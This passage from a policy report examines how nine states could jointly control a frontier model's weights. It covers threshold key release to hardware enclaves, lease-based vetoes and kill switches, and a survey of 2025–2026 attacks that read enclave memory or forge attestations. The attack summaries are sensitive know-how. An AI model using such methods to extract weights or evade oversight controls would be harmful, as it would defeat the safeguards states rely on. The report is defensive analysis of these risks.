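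Attesting later creates a new risk, because the connection works before the client knows whether the attestation is valid. According to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection too early. A release service that sent its share before verifying the attestation would get no protection from it. Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which holds back outgoing data until verification succeeds. It attests the temporary key material that the server contributes to each connection and needs no changes to the application. They ran the server on confidential computing hardware from the Chinese company Hygon.

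The members can use such a channel as a second layer around the encrypted shares. If one layer has a flaw, the host still has to break the other.

### Messages the host can keep for decades

The host can record every encrypted share that crosses its network. If the members encrypt the shares with elliptic-curve cryptography, as most systems did until recently, a future quantum computer could calculate the enclave's private key from its public key, so erasing the private key in 2026 would not help. With that key, the host could decrypt six shares from a single recorded start-up, rebuild the model key and open its old copy of the encrypted file.

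The members therefore need quantum-resistant encryption from the first release. Quantum-resistant signatures are less urgent, because a host that learns to forge signatures in 2045 can deceive a release service then, but cannot use the forgeries to obtain shares that the members sent under quantum-resistant encryption in 2026. The members can accept attestations with ordinary elliptic-curve signatures for now, as long as they stop before anyone can forge those signatures.

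ML-KEM, the US post-quantum standard, is the obvious choice for encrypting the shares. Each member uses the enclave's ML-KEM public key to create a temporary secret and encrypts its share with that secret. Only the enclave holds the private key, so the members don't need a joint version of ML-KEM.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with its unreleased Claude models, that attacks some problems on structured lattices, the kind of mathematical structure behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that against ML-KEM the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. But if ML-KEM were scaled up in a certain way, its resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.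 Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices.

Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that reviewers told CyberScoop current data stays safe.

These assessments describe the attack as it stands, but a recorded share has to stay secret for as long as the model is valuable. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future and does not know whether the improvements will make ML-KEM easier to break. It recommends the highest security level that an application can support, combinations of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which users can replace a scheme quickly. Following this advice would add almost no overhead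 to key release. The members could encrypt each share with both ML-KEM and a scheme that does not use lattices, such as HQC, so that an attacker would have to break both. That would add several kilobytes to a message sent before a terabyte is loaded. Replacing a scheme quickly would protect only future messages, since the host keeps the old ones.

### What a veto can still do

A member can refuse to send its share, but it cannot recall one it has already sent. Once the enclave has decrypted the weights, the model runs without further help from the members. If they want to stop it, they depend on the approved program to stop itself.

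The host controls the network, so it can block a signed order from the states to shut the program down. The enclave cannot distinguish a blocked order from one that nobody sent. A reliable veto therefore requires the program to stop unless it keeps receiving permission. Bostrom's proposed kill switch for data centres uses the same principle.

| Rule | When a veto stops a running model | Work for the members |
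|---|---|---|
| Approval at every start | At the next restart, perhaps months later | None between restarts |
| 24-hour lease with a new key release | Within 24 hours | A full release every day |
| Renewal every hour | Within an hour | A signed permission every hour |

The simplest rule is to require the members' approval each time a machine starts, but this gives them little control over a machine that the host keeps running. A veto would stop new machines from loading the model but would not affect those already running it.

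When a 24-hour lease ends, the enclave erases the weights and has to repeat the whole release. If six members approve a lease at noon and four of them change their minds at one o'clock, the model can run for another 23 hours. A server that generates 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second would produce up to 828 million more in that time. This delay may be acceptable in a dispute about commercial terms, but it would be far too long if the host had begun to use the model for a cyberattack.

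With periodic renewal, the weights stay in memory. The enclave sends a fresh attestation, and the members reply with signed permissions that contain no part of the key. This seems better than releasing the key repeatedly, because the enclave does not have to rebuild the model key every day and expose it again for the minutes that decryption takes. It also makes short leases practical, since a terabyte of weights does not have to be reloaded each time.

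Short leases make the model less reliable. Suppose each release service works 95% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for a threshold of six out of nine. If the enclave made only one attempt at each hourly renewal, about six renewals a year would fail. The enclave can avoid most of these interruptions by requesting renewal well before the lease expires. With a 24-hour lease and hourly attempts from the twelfth hour, only an outage lasting about half a day would stop the model. The members have to choose between tolerating long outages and being able to stop the model quickly.

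Renewal also gives minorities more power. If members approve only at the start, four of the nine can prevent a restart. If every renewal needs six permissions, the same four can also switch off a running model at any time. The members could require fewer permissions to renew than to release, for example five instead of six, but then stopping the model would take five objectors.

### The clock and the code behind a lease

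A lease ends on time only if the enclave measures time correctly, and an ordinary operating system gets the time from hardware that the host controls. *T-Lease* (2021) examines an attacker who changes the clock's value or speed, delays messages, interrupts programs or alters the processor's frequency. If the host slowed the clock to half speed, a 24-hour lease would last 48 hours. *T-Lease* therefore considers only time sources built into the processor or a separate security chip.

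Even with a good clock, the program has to check it often enough. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes enclave software that checks its lease whenever the application reads the time and at least once per second while it is running. If the lease has expired, the application waits for an extension. If the software cannot get one, for instance because the lease server has already given the lease to another copy, it terminates the enclave. At most one copy of a program can hold a given lease, so the members could cap the number of machines running the model by issuing a fixed number of leases.

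The members can depend less on clocks by limiting work instead of time. A permission could allow ten million answers, or a certain number of training steps, and the enclave would keep the count in protected memory. The host would gain nothing by slowing the clock, and if it restarted the machine to reset the count, it would need a new key release. A time limit is still useful, because without one the host could save its remaining answers for a crisis.

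All these limits are instructions in the approved program. A host that takes control of the program can skip them, and a host that extracts the weights can run the model elsewhere without a lease. Harack and colleagues discuss moving the limit into the chip. Under their model-specific inference licensing, the hardware would give full performance only to a package of code and settings that came with a valid licence. They are unsure whether hardware could verify that the operator keeps to the licensed plan.

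A proposed test could help members check whether a veto has worked. The members would send all of a host's declared chips a random problem that a chip could solve within about 50 milliseconds only if it already had a particular model in memory. Loading a different model takes at least several seconds. If every declared chip proved that it held some other, permitted model, the host could not be running the vetoed one on those chips at that moment. The test would not cover undeclared chips, and nobody has yet designed a suitable problem.

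### Thousands of machines

A large service might use 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. If each server runs its own confidential virtual machine and makes its own request, a full start requires 1,250 releases, and every member has to check 1,250 attestations. With daily renewal, each member would receive a request every 69 seconds on average. Software can easily handle that rate, but officials could not review every request themselves. If each server restarted once a month, there would still be about 42 new releases a day, and an official who had to approve each one would soon be approving them out of habit.

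The national authority should therefore approve a policy instead of individual requests. The policy might allow a named model to run on up to 1,250 listed servers until the end of the week, and the release service would apply it automatically. The authority would deal only with exceptions, such as a server that is not on the list or an unusual number of restarts, which could mean that someone is trying to attack the key while it is in memory.

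The members could also send their shares to one enclave, which would rebuild the key, check the other servers and send them the key. One release would then start the whole fleet, and failed servers could restart without contacting nine governments. But the distributing enclave would become the single broker the design was meant to avoid. It would hold the model key for as long as the fleet ran, and a flaw in its verifier could let the host add a server of its own.

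For a project among rival states, separate releases seem worth the extra traffic, at least for inference. Members that choose a distributor should require it to report the identity of every server that receives the key, and no server's lease should outlast the distributor's own.

### Keys for new checkpoints

Training creates new versions of the weights, and the members may want to approve them separately. They might let the host deploy a model that has passed safety tests but not a later, more capable checkpoint. If both files are encrypted with the same model key, releasing it for the first also gives the enclave the key to the second, and only the approved program prevents the enclave from decrypting the later checkpoint.

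Each checkpoint should therefore have its own key. Threshold decryption makes this straightforward, because members can help unwrap the key for one checkpoint and refuse for another.

If members hold plain shares, the training enclave also has to split each new key into nine shares, encrypt one for each member and send them out. The host can block some of these messages. If the enclave went ahead after only six receipts, the host could choose which six members received shares, and each of them would then have a veto over that checkpoint. The enclave should therefore wait for all nine signed receipts before it deletes the previous checkpoint, so one absent member can hold up the process. At one checkpoint per hour, each member would also collect 720 new shares in a 30-day month. These problems are a strong argument for using threshold decryption in training, even though it is immature.

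Hardware failures interrupt long training runs, and the enclaves need the latest checkpoint to resume. They can keep the checkpoint's key in protected memory on several servers, so the run can recover from a single failure without the key being released again. When the members refuse a renewal, the program should save an encrypted checkpoint before it erases the weights. The veto then leaves the project's machines idle but doesn't destroy completed training, which makes it easier for a worried member to use.

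The host controls the disks, so it can also give the enclave an old checkpoint instead of the latest one. It might do this to undo safety training the members had added. The file name in step 3 of the release protocol should therefore be a hash of the file's contents, and each member should check that hash against a signed list of the checkpoints it has approved.

### Tying the weights to particular devices

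The release protocol delivers the model key to any approved machine that requests it. Appendix K of the report by Harack and colleagues outlines a more permanent link between model and hardware, in which an encrypted model would work only on one physical device.

The idea relies on a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret key. The manufacturer would enclose a chip in such an object, which would provide the device's private key. The device would encrypt the model with that key when someone installed it, and a switch would then blow fuses inside the chip so that nobody could install another model. Running the model would also require the key, to encrypt the inputs and decrypt the outputs. Cutting into the enclosure would change the irregularities and so destroy the key.

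Harack and colleagues call this speculative. They do not know whether such an enclosure could withstand ordinary environmental stresses without deforming and making the device useless. They also mention a chip that computes inside its memory, where a random mask flips half of the stored bits. A thief would have to extract the whole mask as well as the model. They warn that this design may be impossible or very impractical for AI.

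Either method would address the weakest point in the release design, when readable weights sit in a GPU that the host can reach. But the blown fuses would prevent the members from installing a new checkpoint, so the method suits a finished model in a small device better than a data centre whose model changes every month. It would also weaken the veto, because a device that contains its own key can run the model without the members' approval. The host could therefore keep using it indefinitely after a dispute.

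The members could keep their veto by making the device's secret only one part of the key. The enclave would need both that part and six members' shares to decrypt the weights. A host could not then use six stolen shares to open the file on another computer, or start the model on the device without the members. This would even hinder a colluding quorum, which can otherwise rebuild the key anywhere. But each device would need its own encrypted copy of the model key, and the project would need a way to make new copies when devices failed. Whoever could make those copies could also make one for an unapproved device.

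## How a host state could break the enclave

The release protocol leaves readable weights in a machine that the host state owns, and only the enclave keeps the host from copying them. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published at least six attacks on the CPU enclaves that Nvidia's GPU protection depends on. Three use cheap circuit boards attached to the server's memory, and three need only software. None of the teams reports stealing a large AI model, but together their attacks extracted keys, read protected memory and forged attestations. A host could use any of these to steal the model.

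The host state is the hardest adversary to keep out because it already has the access that researchers had to arrange for their attacks. It controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. It can open the machines, buy identical ones to practise on, and employ specialists for years. A failed attempt may only crash a server, and crashes are common enough in AI data centres that the other members might not suspect an attack.

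Cloud customers face a milder version of this problem. Chip makers assume that a cloud company might misuse its software but will not tamper with the hardware. As *AMD SEV-SNP* points out, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so its customers trust it with the hardware even though they distrust its software. A host state can take over both the hypervisor and the building, and its partners want protection against software and hardware attacks.

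### Reading the weights or forging an attestation

A host can exploit a broken enclave in two ways. It can wait until the members release the key to an approved machine, then read the key or the weights from that machine's protected memory. Or it can forge an attestation, so the members send their shares to a program the host wrote.

Forging an attestation seems a greater danger to this design than reading protected memory, although either would give the host a permanent copy of the model. To read protected memory, the host has to succeed on a machine that is loading or running the model, whereas it can do the difficult part of forgery in advance. It could extract a signing key from one of its chips before the model exists, check that its forgeries pass, and wait for the next vote. The members would see an ordinary request and send six shares to a program that ignores leases and output limits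 and saves the model key.

Both methods need the members to approve at least one start, so a model that no quorum ever agrees to load stays encrypted whatever the host does to its chips. This protection is weaker once the national authorities approve starts by policy, because one more request would not stand out among the dozens a large fleet makes every day.

The list of approved devices also gives only limited protection. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each machine with Intel's SGX enclaves has its own signing key, so a thief who steals one can impersonate only that machine. But a verifier cannot tell when a report was signed with a stolen key. If the members accepted any genuine chip, the host could buy one server, extract its key in a laboratory and forge as many reports as it liked. The list means the host has to attack a listed chip instead, but those chips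 are in its own territory.

### Two weaknesses in server memory

A server's main memory is on modules that plug into the circuit board, so data travels to and from the CPU over wires that a person can reach. Confidential computing encrypts the data before it leaves the CPU. The physical attacks exploit two shortcuts in how the CPU uses the cipher, rather than breaking the cipher itself.

The encryption is deterministic. As Sakurai explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. If the host records the ciphertext once when it knows the answer is "yes", it can recognise every later "yes" without decrypting anything.

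This trick does not work on arbitrary data, because the cipher handles 16 bytes at a time and the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks are too many for a dictionary. Most of a model's weights are probably too varied to guess this way. But some steps in a cryptographic calculation can produce only a few possible values, so an eavesdropper would do better to target keys.

The other shortcut is that the encryption does not guarantee freshness, so the CPU cannot tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. Suppose an address holds the setting "debugging allowed" and the CPU overwrites it with "debugging forbidden". If the host stops that write from reaching memory, the old ciphertext remains. It still decrypts correctly, so the CPU allows debugging.

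Intel accepted these weaknesses to make enclaves larger and faster. Its earlier enclaves for PCs changed the encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack, but they covered at most 512 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to the aim of protecting up to 1 TB. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a general trend towards enclaves with very low overhead, even when this weakens their resistance to physical attacks. The older, stronger version would be far too small for a project that has to load a terabyte of weights.

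### Attacks through the memory modules

All three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer, a device that sits between the CPU and its memory, for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the host can reach protected data through an address that the CPU does not guard. An earlier attack, described in Wilke's dissertation, could create such duplicate addresses and forge attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP after brief access to the memory modules. AMD responded with a check for duplicates when the server starts, and the attestation now reports whether the server completed it. Battering RAM gets past this check because the interposer creates the duplicates after the server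 has started.

Battering RAM works only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says Battering RAM was specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. The members can avoid the attack by approving only servers with the newer DDR5 memory, which all TDX systems use.

TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, showed that an attacker can also eavesdrop on DDR5. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand electronics and simple soldering irons, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Their interposer can only read traffic, and only on one memory channel, while an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to run TDX. They therefore changed the operating system to store the data they wanted on the channel they could observe. Any host could make the same change, because the enclave's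 design leaves the host in control of the operating system.

The researchers exploited deterministic encryption to find a secret signing key after watching only one signature. To sign a message, the CPU fills a table with precalculated values, then works through the secret key a few bits at a time, reading the table entry for those bits. An observer who recorded the encrypted entries as the CPU wrote them can recognise which one it reads back and so learn the bits. If the program handled four bits at a time, 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit key.

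The stolen key came from a fully updated Intel machine and certifies the keys that sign attestations. The researchers could use it to sign any TDX report without an enclave. They then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, outside any enclave while passing Nvidia's attestation.

They presented a valid GPU report from another computer as their own and hid the swap with a forged CPU quote, so they did not need to break Nvidia's chips. The joint design has the same weakness because it also relies on the CPU's quote to verify the GPU. A host that can sign its own quotes can include a report from any properly configured GPU and send the weights elsewhere.

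Another of their experiments is the closest parallel to stealing a model key. Secret, a blockchain network, keeps transactions private with one master key, which every participating machine stores in an Intel enclave. The researchers took one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. They did not need to forge an attestation. The release protocol also gives the enclave a private key, which it uses to decrypt the members' shares. Using a new key for each request might not help if the host can learn the key from one use. The published experiments were on elliptic-curve keys, so they do not show whether an ML-KEM key would leak in the same way.

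On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine. The program used code written to take the same time whatever the key, a standard defence against timing attacks, but this did not protect the keys because the researchers observed memory rather than timing. They do not report stealing AMD's attestation key. According to Sakurai, Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where an interposer can observe them. AMD's signing, by contrast, takes place in a separate security processor on the chip.

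DDRop followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting research and assembly. TEE.fail is easier to notice because it had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. An intruder can install it in minutes, and the attacker can then do everything else through software.

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness by dropping selected writes to memory. In a TDX server, encrypted page tables determine which parts of physical memory each virtual machine can reach. When the TDX module creates a new table, it fills it with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps contents the attacker prepared earlier, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential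 Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack of its type to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read its data.

The researchers used this access to read the memory of a victim's virtual machine. They could not write a chosen value into its encrypted settings, but they could overwrite the settings with data that decrypts to random noise. Each overwrite had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed was 99.9%. In debug mode, the hypervisor can copy the virtual machine's memory in readable form. The researchers then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation showed no change.

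The researchers also forged an attestation. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then produced a valid report containing the false measurement. In the joint design, such a report would come from a listed CPU, contain the members' fresh challenges and match their reference values. The host would not have to steal a signing key to produce it. If the host controls the program, it can also supply any GPU report it chooses.

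TDX has an optional, stronger setting called cryptographic integrity that prevents the attack on another virtual machine's debug mode. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker alters a virtual machine that uses the attacker's own encryption key. The members should still require the setting if their verifiers can confirm that it is enabled.

### Attacks that need only software

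Inspectors can search a server for an interposer, but they would find nothing after a software-only attack. The host already controls all the software outside the enclave.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Each chip has a unique root secret in its fuses and uses it to derive the keys that sign attestations. AMD designed the derivation so that an attacker cannot pass off old firmware as new. The chip hashes the root secret repeatedly, more times for older firmware versions. Version 10 can calculate the key for version 9 by hashing once more, but it cannot reverse a hash to obtain the key for version 11.

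Anyone who has the root secret can calculate the keys for every version. Shen and Qin obtained it in two stages. They first loaded their own code onto the chip's security processor, using a flaw that AMD had mentioned in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. From there they developed two ways to recover the secret, and published the complete attack code.

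A host with a chip's root secret can run firmware that has a security flaw and sign a report that names the latest version. This defeats one of the members' main responses to such a flaw, which is to reject machines that report an old version number. Firmware updates do not restore trust in that chip, because its future signing keys come from the same secret. The members would have to remove Milan chips from the list.

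Shen and Qin told AMD about the first stage on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. Such delays give manufacturers time to prepare a response, but during those 126 days a host that had found the flaw independently could have used it, and the members would have had no reason to reject a Milan server.

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, attacks a newer AMD chip during startup, when AMD's security processor fills in a table of ownership and access rights for the server's memory. The researchers diverted some of the processor's writes to this table to a graphics card they controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe that the processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. The server then started without errors, although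 part of the real table was still uninitialised.

The hypervisor could then change the table's protections. In one test, the researchers switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine, then read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so that AMD's security processor signed a false report. Mior therefore lets a host do both without an interposer. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card, which every AI server already has.

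The ability to change memory is especially useful against AI servers. Once the weights are on the GPUs and the program has erased the model key, a host that can only read the CPU's memory may no longer find either there. But if it can also write to that memory, it could alter the GPU driver and have the GPUs copy the weights back out.

AMD promises protection against a malicious BIOS, so it treats Mior as a flaw to repair, but more repairs may be needed. Some of the same researchers had corrupted this table during start-up in two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked did not remove. A host state with its own research team could reasonably expect to find another flaw and would have no reason to report it.

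*SKYFALL*, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovers smaller amounts of data from AMD processors. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the CPU leaves part of the machine's saved state in its cache, and the hypervisor can extract it from small timing differences. The researchers used this to recover a disk-encryption key, which is much like a model key. However, they had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the CPU's registers. A real attacker would have to run the virtual machine step by step until the key appeared there. The attack also revealed decrypted microcode, AMD's internal instructions for the CPU, which a host could study for further flaws.

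In August 2026, Intel released firmware updates for vulnerabilities in the TDX module that it rated as high severity (Intel 2026). Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host infers private data from a program's use of the CPU's cache. Intel says that developers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. The leak arises when secret data determines which memory addresses a program uses. In most AI models, the weights have little influence on those addresses, so the attack is probably a greater threat to users' queries and to carelessly written code that handles keys than to the weights.

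### Affected chips and available fixes

| Attack | Affected hardware | Reads protected memory | Forges an attestation | What the members can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Yes | Yes, on Intel SGX | Approve only DDR5 servers |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Some keys | Yes, on Intel | Keep the host away from the memory |
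| DDRop, 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Yes, in TDX's default mode | Yes, on TDX in both modes | Require the stronger mode and keep the host away from the memory |
| Milan root secret, 2026 | AMD Milan | Not by itself | Yes, for any firmware version | Exclude Milan chips |
| Mior, 2026 | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Yes | Yes | Require the fixed firmware |
| Skyfall, 2026 | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Yes, in limited amounts | Not shown | Require the fixed microcode and firmware |

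The Mior team tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. It suspects that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable but had no setup for changing their BIOS. AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reported in mid-November that AMD planned to give server makers further platform firmware, for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. Until those updates reach their servers, the members should probably keep the affected machines off the list, since both attacks are now public.

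On this evidence, a recent, fully updated AMD processor looks somewhat safer against forgery than an Intel one. Researchers have forged TDX attestations through DDR5 memory in two ways, and no software update fixes the underlying weaknesses, whereas AMD can patch the flaw behind Mior. But this is a weak reason to prefer AMD, because DDRop also interferes with AMD's virtual machines, and a state could fund much longer research on AMD's chips than a university team can.

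The manufacturers seem unlikely to fix the vulnerability to physical attacks soon. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans to mitigate TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope and says TEE.fail does not change that. It told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

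This position is reasonable for someone who rents a server from a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose business if it attacked its customers. But a joint AI project would rely on the enclave to withstand attacks by the building's owner, and neither company offers that protection.

### Why the GPU's own memory does not solve this

The interposers work because a server's memory modules can be removed from their sockets. A GPU's memory is inside the chip's package, where probing it would probably destroy the chip. None of the physical attacks described here reads GPU memory, so weights are better protected once they have reached the GPU.

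The weights pass through the CPU's memory in readable form on their way to the GPU. A host that can read that memory while the model loads can copy the model key or the weights. It could also take the session keys that protect the connection to the GPU and use them to decrypt traffic it has recorded.

The members could reduce this exposure by decrypting the weights only on the GPU, so that the CPU handles only ciphertext and a short key. This would help against an attacker who reads memory slowly, but not against one who forges the CPU's attestation. The CPU's software checks and controls the GPU and collects the members' shares, so a host that forges the attestation can substitute its own software and obtain the key before any GPU is involved.

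### Whether it helps to prove where a machine is

Manufacturers leave physical security to the building's owner, so several researchers have tried to prove to a remote verifier which building a machine is in. Chuang and colleagues report that, after TEE.fail, some services began to check the location of their machines or to accept only specific CPUs they know are in secure places.

Rezabek's Proof of Cloud design ties a CPU's attestation to a separate security chip in the server. Rezabek treats the data centre's operator as a disinterested third party, because a cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This is plausible for a company that hosts a customer's payment system, but much less so for a government that could obtain a frontier model, when the training run alone may cost billions of dollars.

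The host state also has power over the cloud provider. In Proof of Cloud, the provider issues the certificate for the server's security chip, so a government could order it to certify a machine in a military laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by a government as one way for an attacker to install DDRop. In that case, the provider could report the machine's location truthfully and still have to let officials open it.

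Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the September 2026 proposal for certifying the identity number of each CPU, fits the joint design better, provided the members' inspectors issue the certificates. The inspectors could also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. But the proposal does not cover tampering with certified machines or with hardware in the supply chain, and a host state could do either.

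Certified locations still help against other attackers. A criminal group, a non-member state, or a member state that does not host the model could not use a chip in its own laboratory to impersonate an approved machine, even with a stolen signing key. The host also loses its easiest attack, which is to work undisturbed on a server that no inspector has seen, and has to reach one of the listed machines instead.

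A host state needs only one interposer to break the enclave, and random inspections are as unlikely to find it among the 10,000 or more memory modules in a large fleet as to find a single altered chip. The members would do better to prevent access to the machines, with foreign guards, seals on every server and enclosures that erase a machine's secrets when someone opens them.

These safeguards also have to start before the inspectors arrive, because a host that has already extracted a CPU's signing key can remove the interposer and hand over an apparently untouched server. The key will still work after the inspectors have sealed and certified the machine. Sakurai suggests that when owners install a machine, they reset the information that could be used for forgery, and Intel offers a factory reset for this purpose. Resetting would not help with a Milan chip, whose root secret is in its fuses.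 The safest course would be for the members to guard the processors from the factory onwards, or at least to buy them through a channel that the host does not control.

If an inspector finds a broken seal, the members can revoke the machine's certificate and refuse to renew its lease. They should also assume that the host has copied every model the machine has loaded since the last inspection. They can't check this, because the host could have taken the weights without leaving a trace in the attestation.

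## Single points of failure outside the enclave

Splitting the key stops an attacker who needs the members' shares and cannot collect enough. But several people and companies could get the weights, or halt the project, without holding any share. In the table, "theft" means obtaining a readable copy of the weights, and "unauthorised use" means running or retraining the model without the members' consent.

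| Component | Who controls it | What its failure allows | Does the threshold help? | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys that certify chips and sign firmware | Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Theft | No, because honest members send their shares to false hardware | A record of each chip's own key; a second manufacturer's attestation |
| Certificate and revocation servers | The same companies | Stoppage, or theft if the company fails to revoke a broken chip | No | The members' own copies and revocation lists |
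| Agreed software | Its authors and whoever compiles it | Theft or unauthorised use | Yes, if members review and compile it separately | Reproducible builds, short programs, outside reviewers |
| Verifier shared by all members | Whoever writes or runs it | Theft, unauthorised use or stoppage | No | Separate verifiers with independently written code |
| First encryption of the weights | The operator of the training cluster | Theft | No | Training inside attested enclaves |
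| Leftover readable copy | Whoever has it | Theft and unauthorised use | No | Encrypted checkpoints from the start; supervised destruction of disks |

### How a manufacturer could fake an enclave

A verifier trusts an attestation because a chain of certificates links the chip's signature to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could create a new key on an ordinary computer, certify that it belongs to a genuine chip, and use it to sign any report. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone able to certify a key can do this without a chip. All nine members' verifiers would accept the report, so the attack would succeed whether the threshold was six or nine.

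Either the CPU manufacturer or the GPU manufacturer could defeat attestation alone by issuing a false certificate. An ordinary computer with a false CPU certificate could pass as a confidential virtual machine. If a fake device used a false GPU certificate to pass as an H100, the approved software would load the weights into it.

A manufacturer can get around the list of approved devices by putting an approved chip's identity number in a false certificate. Inspectors could instead record each chip's permanent public key when they install it, at least for Nvidia's GPUs, which have such a key. A forger would then need the matching private key from inside the listed chip. Gloria Z describes the companies as generating these keys and fusing them into the chips, in which case the manufacturer could keep copies. Deriving the key from a physical unclonable function would avoid this.

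The manufacturer could also sign malicious firmware, which the chip's secure boot would accept. If the chip reported the new firmware's hash correctly, the members' verifiers would reject it. But if the new firmware replaced the component that takes or signs the measurements, the chip could report the approved hash while its protection was switched off. On a closed chip, outsiders cannot easily tell which components a signed update can replace.

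A manufacturer has good commercial reasons not to do any of this, since customers buy its enclaves to keep secrets. A government could still secretly compel it to cooperate, or steal its signing key. The members could record every certificate they accept in a shared append-only log, which would preserve evidence of a forgery, but the host could already have the weights by the time anyone noticed.

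### How a manufacturer could stop the project

Manufacturers need the power to revoke certificates so that customers stop trusting broken chips, but they could use the same power against a working project. A manufacturer could revoke one intermediate certificate and invalidate every chip below it, which might be the whole fleet. If the members required a fresh attestation every hour to renew a lease, machines that were already running would stop too.

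If verifiers reject a chip whenever they cannot reach the manufacturer's revocation server, an ordinary outage could prevent the model from starting. If they accept the chip anyway, an attacker who disrupts the connection can use a chip that the manufacturer revoked the day before. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a signed revocation list for a few days after it is issued.

Each member runs its own verifier, so the members can overrule a revocation they consider political if they keep their own copies of the certificates and reference files. They could not replace Nvidia's security updates or its supply of spare chips. If Nvidia stopped signing firmware for the project, the members would have to choose, at the next serious flaw, between leaving the weights exposed and switching the model off. They should switch it off, but this would give Nvidia, or a government with power over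 it, a veto that the treaty does not grant.

### American law and the chip supply

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so under Forethought's plan the US government would have authority over the largest host site and every manufacturer. The other eight founders could not count on the manufacturers to resist an American seizure. The United States would be better protected against theft by the other founders, because if Germany or Japan hosted machines and tried to steal the model, it would have to break the hardware without the manufacturer's help.

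The US government has already used its authority over chips to restrict access by law. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop buyers from evading existing restrictions by using American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know the chips will go to data centres that provide significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. It sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s.

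According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement can also apply after delivery, when someone who holds the chips starts using them to serve such customers above the limit, even if that person had no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers associated software, which might include the firmware and drivers an enclave needs.

The provisions on Chinese customers would probably not affect a project made up only of the United States and its close allies, but they could affect one that included China. The rule also covers some countries on friendly terms with the United States. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters or parent companies.

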